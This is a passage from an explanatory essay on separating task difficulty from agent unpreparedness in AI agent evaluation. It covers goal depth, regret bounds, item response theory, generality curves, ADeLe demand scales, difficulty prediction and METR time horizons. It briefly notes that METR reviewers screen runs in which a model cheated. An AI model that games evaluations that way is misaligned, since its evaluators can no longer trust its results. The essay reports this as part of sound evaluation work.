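The agent is equally good at single steps in every row. At depth 50, even the best policy fails 39% of the time, so the task's difficulty explains part of the agent's 8% success rate. The rest is due to the agent, which succeeds only about an eighth as often as the best policy.

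The same 8% at depth 50 could also come from the task alone or from the agent alone. If no policy could do better than 0.95 on each sub-goal, $\delta$ would be 0 and no agent could score higher. If the best policy never failed, $\delta$ would be 0.92 and a better agent could raise the score to 100%. We therefore can't tell from the agent's score alone whether the attainable maximum is low or the agent falls far short of it.

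Compounding also distorts comparisons between domains. Suppose an agent completes each sub-goal with probability 0.99 in its home domain and 0.95 in a new one, while the ceiling stays at 0.99. Its success rate would fall by four percentage points on one-step goals and from 61% to 8% on fifty-step goals, even though it is equally unprepared in both tests.

The arithmetic depends heavily on independence, which real tasks often violate. If the agent notices its failures and can retry each failed sub-goal once, its success rate per sub-goal rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, and it succeeds 88% of the time at depth 50. If instead the agent completely misunderstands 5% of tasks and never errs on the rest, it succeeds 95% of the time at every depth.

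In the formal account, an agent has unlimited attempts at an "eventually" sub-goal. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any chosen state, some policy reaches it with probability 1. The policy heads for the target and tries again after each slip, and it eventually succeeds because no state can trap it. A goal made of fifty "eventually" sub-goals therefore has an attainable maximum of 1. The maximum falls only when the agent has to get something right immediately, on a single attempt. Greater depth makes a low maximum possible but does not guarantee one.

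### The maintenance robot in a rusty plant

Suppose the maintenance robot can either attempt the repair or look for the engineer, but not both. The repair takes ten operations that must all work the first time. Each has a 95% chance of doing so, which gives the repair about a 60% chance of success. The robot would find the engineer 30% of the time, so it follows the best policy and attempts the repair.

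The robot then moves to a plant with rusty bolts, where each operation works with probability 0.85. A repair now succeeds only 20% of the time, so the best policy is to look for the engineer. The robot has no information about the rust and keeps repairing. The best achievable score falls from 0.60 to 0.30, while the robot's score falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so its $\delta$ is about 0.34.

The robot can carry out every operation as well as the rust allows. Its regret comes from one outdated probability, the success rate per operation. If it knew that this rate had fallen below about 0.89, where the two options are equally good, it would go and find the engineer.

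### What an agent has to know to achieve deep goals

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues makes this link between knowledge and regret general. Anyone who can present a bounded agent with goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. Let $P$ be the true probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat P$ the estimate. For $n>1$, the theorem guarantees that

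$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$, $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.11, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. An agent that reaches a tenth of the attainable maximum for all goals up to depth 501 must contain an equally accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P=0.01$, the possible error at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

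In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot slides a block towards a target, and the block lands on it with probability 0.7, a number we don't know. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press a green button and then hit the target at most $k$ times in ten slides, or press a red button and then hit it more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence where the block lands, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and the button shows us which one it chose. With $k=6$, "more than 6" has a probability of 65%, so a perfect agent presses red. With $k=7$, "at most 7" has a probability of 62%, so it presses green. The switch at $k=7$ gives us an estimate of 7/10 for the unknown probability.

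An agent with $\delta=0.5$ only has to reach half of the best success rate. It might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8. More slides narrow this range, but each slide adds two sub-goals (set up the slide, then hit or miss), and the button adds one. Ten slides therefore need a depth of 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 slides.

This proof requires an agent that never randomises, whereas language models usually choose their output partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as $\delta$ is below 0.5. A limit makes sense because an agent that picks its button by tossing a coin always gets at least half of the attainable maximum, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser, and in the case above ($P=0.5$, depth 51, $\delta=0.1$)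 the possible error rises from 0.11 to about 0.19. But the new proof requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals, each with only two alternative sequences.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that the transition probabilities can't be recovered from an agent whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the target. If every action is equally likely to do so, any choice is optimal, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. An agent can therefore perform optimally on one-step goals while knowing nothing about the probabilities, and this performance guarantees nothing about how it will do on longer goals.

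Richens and colleagues tested the reconstruction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, small enough to compute the attainable maximum for every goal they used. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length. They then measured the average error of the recovered probabilities:

| | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
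| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals up to depth 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| Goals up to depth 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the well-trained agents but made little difference for the others, which had little knowledge to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes $\delta=1$, so strictly speaking the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average relative regret to 0.04.

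However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so finding a model in their choices is unsurprising. The experiment supports the reconstruction method. For agents without an explicit model, the claim depends on the proof, which shows that the agent's choices contain the information but not that the agent plans with it.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in an unfamiliar domain can be dependable on long goals only if it can learn how the domain works. Otherwise it must keep learning after it arrives, at whatever speed the domain allows. Their theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment, and a related theorem shows that robustness to shifts in the environment also requires causal knowledge.

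### Counting actions and grading goals

Most benchmark designers use simpler measures of difficulty than goal depth. According to Hartmann and Koller, the most common objective indicator is the minimum number of actions a task requires, and several studies have found that this number affects agents' performance. They also list the number of available actions, the number of different actions a solution needs, and the number of objects involved.

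The minimum number of actions counts the steps an agent needs if it already knows the way, so it is the same for the ten-move combination lock as for a ten-step corridor. Like the complexity of a domain, it also depends on the list of commands.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale of goal complexity for regulators and developers. It grades agents by the goals they can pursue and uses four well-known systems as examples.

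| Level | What the agent can pursue | Systems at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GC.0 | No goal | |
| GC.1 | A single goal, fairly directly | |
| GC.2 | A single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go |
| GC.3 | A complex goal that it breaks into sub-goals and pursues fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Many sub-goals that it has to balance and put in order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's self-driving car |
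| GC.5 | Goals it generates itself, and vague instructions it has to interpret | |

AlphaGo is below ChatGPT-3.5 on this scale because it has only one aim, to win the game. If we counted actions instead, a game of Go, which can take hundreds of moves, would be more complex than most requests to a chatbot. The scale also has no equivalent of $\delta$. An agent's level depends on whether it "is able to" break down a complex goal, not on how often it succeeds or how often anyone could. That may be enough for deciding how closely to supervise a system, which is what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had in mind, but we can't use it to tell whether an agent fails because the task is hard or because the agent is unprepared.

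In their discussion, they count a goal as more complex if it comes with a constraint, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, or if the agent has to trade off several aims. Goal depth omits this. Richens and colleagues limit the timing of sub-goals to "now", "next" and "eventually", leaving out "always", which is normally used to write a standing rule such as "never block the fire exit".

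### What depth does not measure

A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals, regardless of how hard each one is. Two goals of depth 10 can have very different best achievable success rates. The best policy achieves the whole goal about 90% of the time if it achieves each sub-goal with probability 0.99, but about 3% of the time if that probability is 0.70.

The count also depends on how the goal is written. The combination lock goal has a depth of 10 if it lists every move, but 1 if it only requires the door to be open eventually. When a goal allows alternative sequences, the longest one sets the depth, even if the best policy never uses it. The maintenance robot's goal therefore has a depth of 10 in both plants, although the best policy in the rusty plant involves only one sub-goal, finding the engineer.

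Users rarely state their goals as lists of conditions. Hartmann and Koller give an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer tasks, in which the agent is told to play a playlist with enough songs for the day's workout. The agent has to find out how long the workout is and which playlists are long enough before it knows what would count as success.

The assumption that no mistake is permanent often fails too. In AppWorld, an agent can delete records that it needs later. In GoldMiner, a planning puzzle, it can destroy the gold with the laser it was meant to use on the surrounding rock. When such mistakes are possible, the best achievable performance can be below 1 even for "eventually" sub-goals, and a careless first step may make the goal permanently unreachable.

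For these reasons, depth is most useful for comparing goals of the same kind, written in the same way, within one environment. If the parcel robot has to sort five parcels in a row at one site and fifty at the other, the second goal is deeper, so we should expect a lower score there even if nothing else has changed. But we can't learn from depth whether torn labels or polished floors make each parcel harder to sort.

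### When nobody knows the maximum

Richens and colleagues could compute $J^*$ because their environment had 20 states. Nobody can compute it for most tasks that people give to language-model agents, so researchers have to use the best known solution instead, which is often written by a person. Some benchmarks score an agent by comparing its actions with a human reference sequence. Hartmann and Koller call this a conservative measure, because most tasks have several correct solutions.

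Measuring regret against the best known method instead of the best achievable performance can make the agent look better than it is. Suppose the best known method succeeds 80% of the time and the agent 60%. The relative regret appears to be 0.25. If someone later finds a method that succeeds 96% of the time, the regret is at least 0.375, although neither the agent nor the task has changed. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the regret can't exceed 0.40. Even before the better method appeared, we could therefore say that $\delta$ on this task lay between 0.25 and 0.40.

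This range is often good enough. When the best known method is nearly perfect, the two limits almost meet. When it succeeds 5% of the time and the agent 4%, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.96, and we learn very little about how much of the failure is the agent's. (The agent's own maximum is a separate unknown, which takes different methods to estimate.)

### When the agent cannot see which domain it is in

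Hartmann and Koller found that in realistic tasks the agent rarely sees the full state. The exceptions are mostly small artificial problems, such as arranging objects on a nine-by-nine grid. Cifuentes extends the world-model theorem to partly observed environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to domain shift, in which the agent sees its current state but has to work out which of several domains it is in from what happens to it.

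Suppose two domains require different actions at the same state for the same goal. Let $\rho$ be the least probability with which near-optimal policies pass through that state, $t$ the latest step at which they get there, and $\Delta$ the value lost by choosing wrongly. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's regret in every domain is below

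$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\Delta$$

then the contents of its memory at that state must differ between the two domains. An agent that tosses a coin there would have at least this much regret, so the theorem amounts to saying that an agent can beat guesswork only by remembering something about the domain. They also prove that a memory good enough to predict the values of a suitable set of test goals contains an approximate model of what each action does locally.

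These results were tested in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is at either the upper or the lower end. In one domain the "up" and "down" commands work normally, and in the other they are reversed. An agent that commits to one command at the fork succeeds half the time. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Three kinds of agent with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. An agent that had no memory but received the domain's label always succeeded.

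Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of training recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, rather than from the hidden domain. Even with the label, a recurrent network succeeded only 78% of the time.

The researchers also tried to identify the domain from each agent's internal state. When an agent first reached the fork, their guesses were no better than chance. After an agent with memory had entered one arm and come back, their guesses were right at least 97% of the time.

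The experiment doesn't quite match the theorem, which measures regret against a policy that suits the domain from the first step. In ForkWorld, no agent can keep its regret below the threshold, because the corridor gives no information about the commands and the first choice at the fork is always a guess. The experiment instead shows that memory helps after a trial move. ForkWorld also hides only the identity of the domain, whereas a web agent or a warehouse robot can't observe much of the current state either.

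Like the door with two levers, an unfamiliar domain therefore has two best achievable scores. The first is the score of a policy that already suits the domain, and the second is the score of the best policy that has to find out which domain it is in. In ForkWorld the two scores differ by a couple of wasted moves, because the agent can turn back. The agent can't turn back at the door, so if it opens the door half of the time, its regret is 0.5 measured against the first score and zero measured against the second.

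## Can difficulty be inferred from who succeeds and who fails?

Exam boards learn how hard a question is by giving it to many candidates and counting how many get it right. The same approach works for AI agents. It requires no shortest program and no complete map of the environment, only a table of results such as this invented one:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
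| Agent A | success | success | failure | not tried |
| Agent B | not tried | success | success | failure |
| Agent C | success | failure | failure | not tried |

Agents A and B both succeeded at two tasks out of three. B is probably the better agent, because it solved Task 3, which neither of the other two agents solved, and missed only Task 1, which both of them solved. But this reasoning is circular, because we infer the tasks' difficulty from the agents' results and then use that difficulty to judge the agents. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids this circularity by estimating task difficulty and agent ability together.

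### Abilities and difficulties on one scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version of the method in 1960. It gives each agent $a$ a single ability $\theta_a$ and each task $t$ a single difficulty $\beta_t$, and only the difference between them matters:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_a-\beta_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\beta_t)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half of the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

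To fit the model, a computer starts from arbitrary abilities and difficulties and calculates how probable they make each result in the table. It then adjusts the numbers until the table as a whole is as probable as possible, ignoring tasks that an agent never tried. This method breaks down when there are few results. The only agent that tried Task 4 failed, so a higher difficulty always improves the fit and the best estimate is infinite. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties follow bell curves centred on zero. They also estimate a range of plausible values for each number, so that one badly measured agent distorts the estimates for the tasks it tried less.

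The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. Krsteski and Meyer therefore set the average ability to zero, which means that an agent of average ability solves a task of difficulty 0 half of the time. If the agents in next year's table are stronger on average, the same task will get a lower number. Two tables with no agents or tasks in common can't be put on one scale.

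Differences between tasks are sturdier. Take the agents that solved exactly one of Tasks 1 and 2. According to the model, the odds that they solved Task 1 rather than Task 2 are

$$\frac{P(\text{solves 1, fails 2})}{P(\text{fails 1, solves 2})}=\frac{e^{\theta_a-\beta_1}}{e^{\theta_a-\beta_2}}=e^{\beta_2-\beta_1}$$

Agent ability cancels out. If 40 agents solved only Task 1 and 10 solved only Task 2, then Task 2 is harder by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 units, whether those 50 agents were weak or strong. So a fitted difficulty need not depend on which agents took the test, provided that the same tasks are hard for all of them. That condition fails if an agent has practised on problems like Task 2, or if its scaffold lacks a tool that Task 1 requires.

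### Success plotted against difficulty

Once the tasks have difficulties, we can plot how often an agent succeeds at each level. The result is its agent characteristic curve. In item response theory the curve has an S shape by assumption. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, propose two measures that work for a curve of any shape. With $\psi(h)$ for the success rate at difficulty $h$, capability is the area under the curve:

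$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh$$

In their example, an agent has an average success rate of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. If testers add thousands of impossible tasks, the average falls towards zero. Capability, the area under the curve, stays at 3.32 because the agent's success rate on the new tasks is zero, which adds no area. Adding impossible tasks would, however, lower the success rate of Burnell and colleagues' navigating agent.

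The other measure, generality, is how steeply the success rate falls as difficulty rises. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, while another solves half of the tasks at every level up to 8. Both have a capability of 4, but the first is more general because it fails no easy tasks. At equal capability, a steeper fall has to start at a higher difficulty, so it isn't a sign of weakness.

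Real curves are often too jagged to have a meaningful slope. A later version of the measure therefore uses the spread,

$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

and defines generality as $1/S$. The spread is 0 for the first agent above and 4 for the second. A normalised form runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent whose success has nothing to do with difficulty.

Researchers have applied these measures to people, animals and AI systems, partly to test whether more capable agents are less general, as a long-disputed hypothesis about human intelligence would suggest. Among 496 people who attempted 23 mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Among 48 people who took the C-test, the letter-series test described earlier, the correlation was 0.36, so the more capable people were if anything more general. More capable agents were clearly less general only among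 programs that classify iris flowers, and only under one of two ways of measuring how hard a flower is to classify.

Individual cases are more useful for understanding unfamiliar domains. Two computer programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on the letter series but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed simple series of other kinds. In a test with distorted pictures, people and monkeys always recognised more than 60% of the objects at the lowest difficulties, but none of the six neural networks did.

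Low generality can also mean that the difficulty scale is wrong for the agent. Ten rats had to tell new odours from ones they had smelled before, with up to 72 odours in a session. The number of odours to remember hardly affected their success, so either the rats were erratic or that number isn't what makes the task hard for them.

If a new domain is only harder, its tasks lie further to the right on the agent's existing curve of success against difficulty, but if the agent is unprepared, it fails at difficulties it used to handle and the curve itself drops. This distinction separates the two causes only if difficulty is measured independently of the failures we want to explain. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure it with a fixed reference agent. In their grid world, a task's difficulty is one minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time. New floor textures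 would not affect a random walker, so any extra failures they cause in the agent being tested would show up as a drop in its curve. The method fails for long tasks, because a random walker almost never succeeds and every difficulty is close to 1.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a rival proposal that does without the difficulty axis. It argues that evaluators should measure a model's generality instead of its intelligence, and defines generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. In the notation used here this is $J(\pi,D)$, so it has the weaknesses of any average score. One, which the paper acknowledges, is that an agent that fails only trivial tasks can have the same mean as one that fails only the hardest. The paper therefore brings back the characteristic curve and defines generality a second time, as $1/S$.

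Their formula for $S$, however, measures how widely the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves scatter around their average. By this measure, an agent that solves only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 is exactly as general as one that solves only tasks between 0 and 1, even though the first fails all the easy tasks. The earlier formula gives them spreads of about 4.2 and 0, respectively, which fits the idea of generality much better.

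### Scoring the demands of each question

A difficulty scale that depends neither on the agents under test nor on a random walker has to be based on the tasks themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They score each question from 0 to "5 or more" on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental demands such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, based on how long the question takes, and atypicality, based on how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

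Volume accounts for how small errors compound, as they also do with goal depth. For example, a set of ten easy sums that counts as correct only if all ten are right scores low for quantitative reasoning but higher for volume.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 demand scores. GPT-4o had a written description and three examples for each level of each scale. Five people also scored a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

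Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each model and each scale, Zhou and colleagues drew a characteristic curve, using only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one plotted. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve passes 50% success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the questions behind that curve correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, Llama's success rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The main difference from item response theory is that the calculation uses no other model's results, so testing a new model would not change Llama's ability either.

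The profiles can also help explain why a model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the likely cause is that its ability on the second scale is lower than the question demands.

To test how well the scales predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only the 19 numbers as input. They scored the predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the AUC was 0.84 on new questions from tasks included in the training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on tasks included in its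 training, but only 0.79 on new ones, and its AUC fell much more on new benchmarks. Using abstract demands instead of wording therefore helped most on new benchmarks.

The decline to 0.75 was uneven across models. The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard questions, since their best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5. That shortage matters more now, because the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The questions were also all text with a single answer, and we can't tell from a "logical reasoning" score how well an agent will recover after deleting the wrong file.

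### Predicting difficulty before any agent has tried

Krsteski and Meyer studied tasks in which agents act over many steps, using results from 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' successes and failures, then tried to predict those estimates from the task descriptions alone.

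Such predictions would save a lot of computing. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten full attempts at each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), against about 4 million for their method. In that method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes some reasoning about the task. Smaller open models then process the reasoning, and at each token the researchers record the entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. The full predictor combines these entropy values with other information, such as the length of the task description, the benchmark the task comes from and an embedding (a numerical summary of meaning) of the reasoning.

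The predictor estimated each task's difficulty relative to the other tasks in its benchmark, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks could not improve its results. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Information used | Benchmarks seen in training | An unseen benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
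| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, from one open model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 may be enough to sort new candidate tasks for an existing benchmark into likely easy and likely hard. At 0.225, the predictor accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. So the difficulty predictor, like the agents, does worse in unfamiliar domains, and a more flexible predictor didn't help. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, the one that did best on familiar benchmarks (0.475) did worst on unseen ones (0.130).

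These correlations look poor next to the AUCs of 0.8 and above that are common in this field, and Krsteski and Meyer show why the two are not comparable. In item response theory, the score for an attempt is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, $\theta_a-\hat\beta_t$. With $a$ and $t$ for the agent and task of a random success, and $a'$ and $t'$ for those of a random failure, the AUC is

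$$\text{AUC}=P(\theta_a-\hat\beta_t>\theta_{a'}-\hat\beta_{t'})$$

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the two $\hat\beta$ terms cancel and only $P(\theta_a>\theta_{a'})$ remains. This probability is well above one half because successes come mostly from strong agents and failures mostly from weak ones. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and a weak agent solves 20% of the same tasks. A random success then has an 80% chance of coming from the strong agent, and a random failure has an 80% chance of coming from the weak one. With ties counting half, the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

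In Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty yields an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises this to 0.806, although this does not distinguish harder from easier tasks within a benchmark. Even the fitted difficulties reach only 0.937. For the ADeLe figures, a constant would score only 0.5 because each predictor covers one model, but some of their AUC may still come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

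### A faulty task and a memorised one

When agents find a task much harder or easier than its description suggests, the predictor may not have accounted for something about the task. Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. Both tasks concern Django, a toolkit for building websites, and both appeared in an OpenAI audit. The difficulties are in standard deviations from the benchmark's average.

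| | Agents' success rate | Predicted difficulty | Observed difficulty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| django-14725 | 9.0% | 0.05 | 1.46 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | 71.8% | 0.05 | −0.51 | −0.56 |

The auditors had found that the instructions for the first task left out information needed to pass its tests. They discussed the second as an example of contamination, meaning models had probably seen the problem or its solution in training. Both gaps are in the expected direction.

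This evidence is weak, though. The predicted difficulty is the same for both tasks, so the contrast between them comes entirely from the agents' results and is already visible in the success rates. If predictions correlate with difficulty at about 0.4, a typical gap is around 0.9 standard deviations, which makes −0.56 unremarkable. Krsteski and Meyer call the exercise a small case study and leave open whether it could lead to automatic audits. To find out, someone would have to rank all 500 tasks in the benchmark by the size of the gap and check whether the faulty and memorised ones fall at the extremes.

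### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

The same agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A difficulty estimate can explain only the part of the agent's record that stays the same between attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates this part from the part that varies, using collections in which the same agent tried the same task several times.

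One agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.900 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUC is exactly 0.5 because all ten runs get the same score. Large collections of results have the same structure. In two collections with a single model each, more than 99.93% of the comparisons that make up the AUC were between runs of different tasks.

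Many developers want a monitor that stops an agent's run when it is heading for failure. Published AUCs for such monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached up to 0.945 without any monitoring, using only how often the agent failed the same task on its other attempts. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that watched the first few turns scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In simulations built from recorded runs, early stopping became worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

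The signal grew stronger later in a run, at least for weaker models. In one collection it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In another, which covered 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. Most of the data came from coding, and the comparison leaves out every task that an agent always solved or always failed. Even so, a single failed run in a new domain is weak evidence about either the domain or the agent, and we need several attempts at each task before we can say much about its difficulty.

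The study also offers some evidence on how far difficulty carries over from one agent to another. Two open models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, and their per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.86. In a simulation with a limited budget, one model solved about 167 tasks when it took them in order of the other model's success rate per unit of cost, compared with 53 when it went through them in turn. In a different collection, the model solved fewer tasks on average when the allocation started from the results of weaker models in another scaffold (46.1) than when it started from no information (52.5).

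### What a fitted difficulty absorbs

The main objection to inferring difficulty from results is that $\beta_t$ reflects everything that makes agents succeed or fail. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge that this includes whether the task can be done at all, how strict the grading is, how familiar the task is, and noise. In their fit, the Django task with the missing information has a difficulty of 2.58 and the memorised one has −2.35. From these values alone, we can't distinguish the first from a sound task that is hard, or the second from a sound task that is easy.

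The formula also assumes that a sufficiently able agent succeeds almost every time. If chance limits even the best policy to 50%, strong agents will fail half of their attempts and the task's estimated difficulty will be high. A low maximum success rate, a demanding solution and a widespread lack of preparation therefore all raise the same estimate, even though we want to tell these causes apart.

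Fixed demand scales address part of this objection, since their results don't depend on which other models were tested. Contamination is harder to address, because GPT-4o rates a question's atypicality from its text, without access to any model's training data. Each question also gets one atypicality score for all models, even though one model may have memorised it and another may never have been trained on it.

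ADeLe's demand scores also miss most broken tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a follow-up on measuring models' tendencies, describes the demands as what a fully competent solver must meet to answer correctly. If the answer key is wrong, even that solver fails, and the demand scores don't reflect the error.

The scales also depend on which language model does the rating, since a newer one might assign different levels. Language models are not reliable judges of difficulty in general. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* reports a study in which more than 20 of them estimated how hard exam questions would be for people. Their rankings had an average correlation below 0.50 with students' results, and GPT-5's correlation was 0.34. Estimating overall difficulty for someone else is a vaguer task than matching a question to written levels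 with examples, but the result is still a reason to keep checking the scores against people.

We can also detect lack of preparation by comparing two tasks, because ability cancels out of the comparison. Exam boards do something similar when they check whether a question is unfair to one group of candidates. Suppose many robots, some trained on rough floors and some on polished ones, try to sort the same two parcels, one on each kind of floor. Among the rough-floor robots that sort only one parcel, 40 sort the one on the rough floor and 10 the one on the polished floor, which is a difference in difficulty of 1.4 units. Among the polished-floor robots that sort only one, the split is 25 to 25. The polished floor is therefore no harder in itself, but it is unfamiliar to the first group. If a torn label adds 1.4 units of difficulty in both groups, it makes the task harder whichever floor the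 robot trained on.

The comparison requires agents that have practised different things. Developers train many language models on much the same text, so there may be no group with experience of the new domain. When every available agent has the same gap in its training, the results look the same as they would if the tasks were hard.

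## Is human working time a good measure of difficulty for machines?

People can serve as the missing comparison group, because they learn differently from language models and don't share the gaps in the models' training. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Krsteski and Meyer call human completion time a gold standard for measuring the difficulty of agents' tasks.

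Like Burden and Hernández-Orallo's random walker, people provide a reference that doesn't depend on the agent being tested, but unlike the walker, they can finish long tasks.

### From working time to a time horizon

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

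METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The formula uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty inferred from agents' results. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

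Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at each of five task lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes | Success rate | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 46 | 92% | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 38 | 76% | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 26 | 52% | 50% |
| 4.3 hours | 11 | 22% | 23% |
| 17 hours | 4 | 8% | 8% |

The best fit has a slope of about 0.6 and crosses 50% at 64 minutes, which is the model's 50% time horizon. It crosses 80% at about 13 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a fifth as long. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not the model's, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

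The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is a rough check on how errors accumulate. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed more of the short tasks than that rate predicts, as we would expect if some short tasks are hard for it for reasons unrelated to length.

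### Current values and the shortage of long tasks

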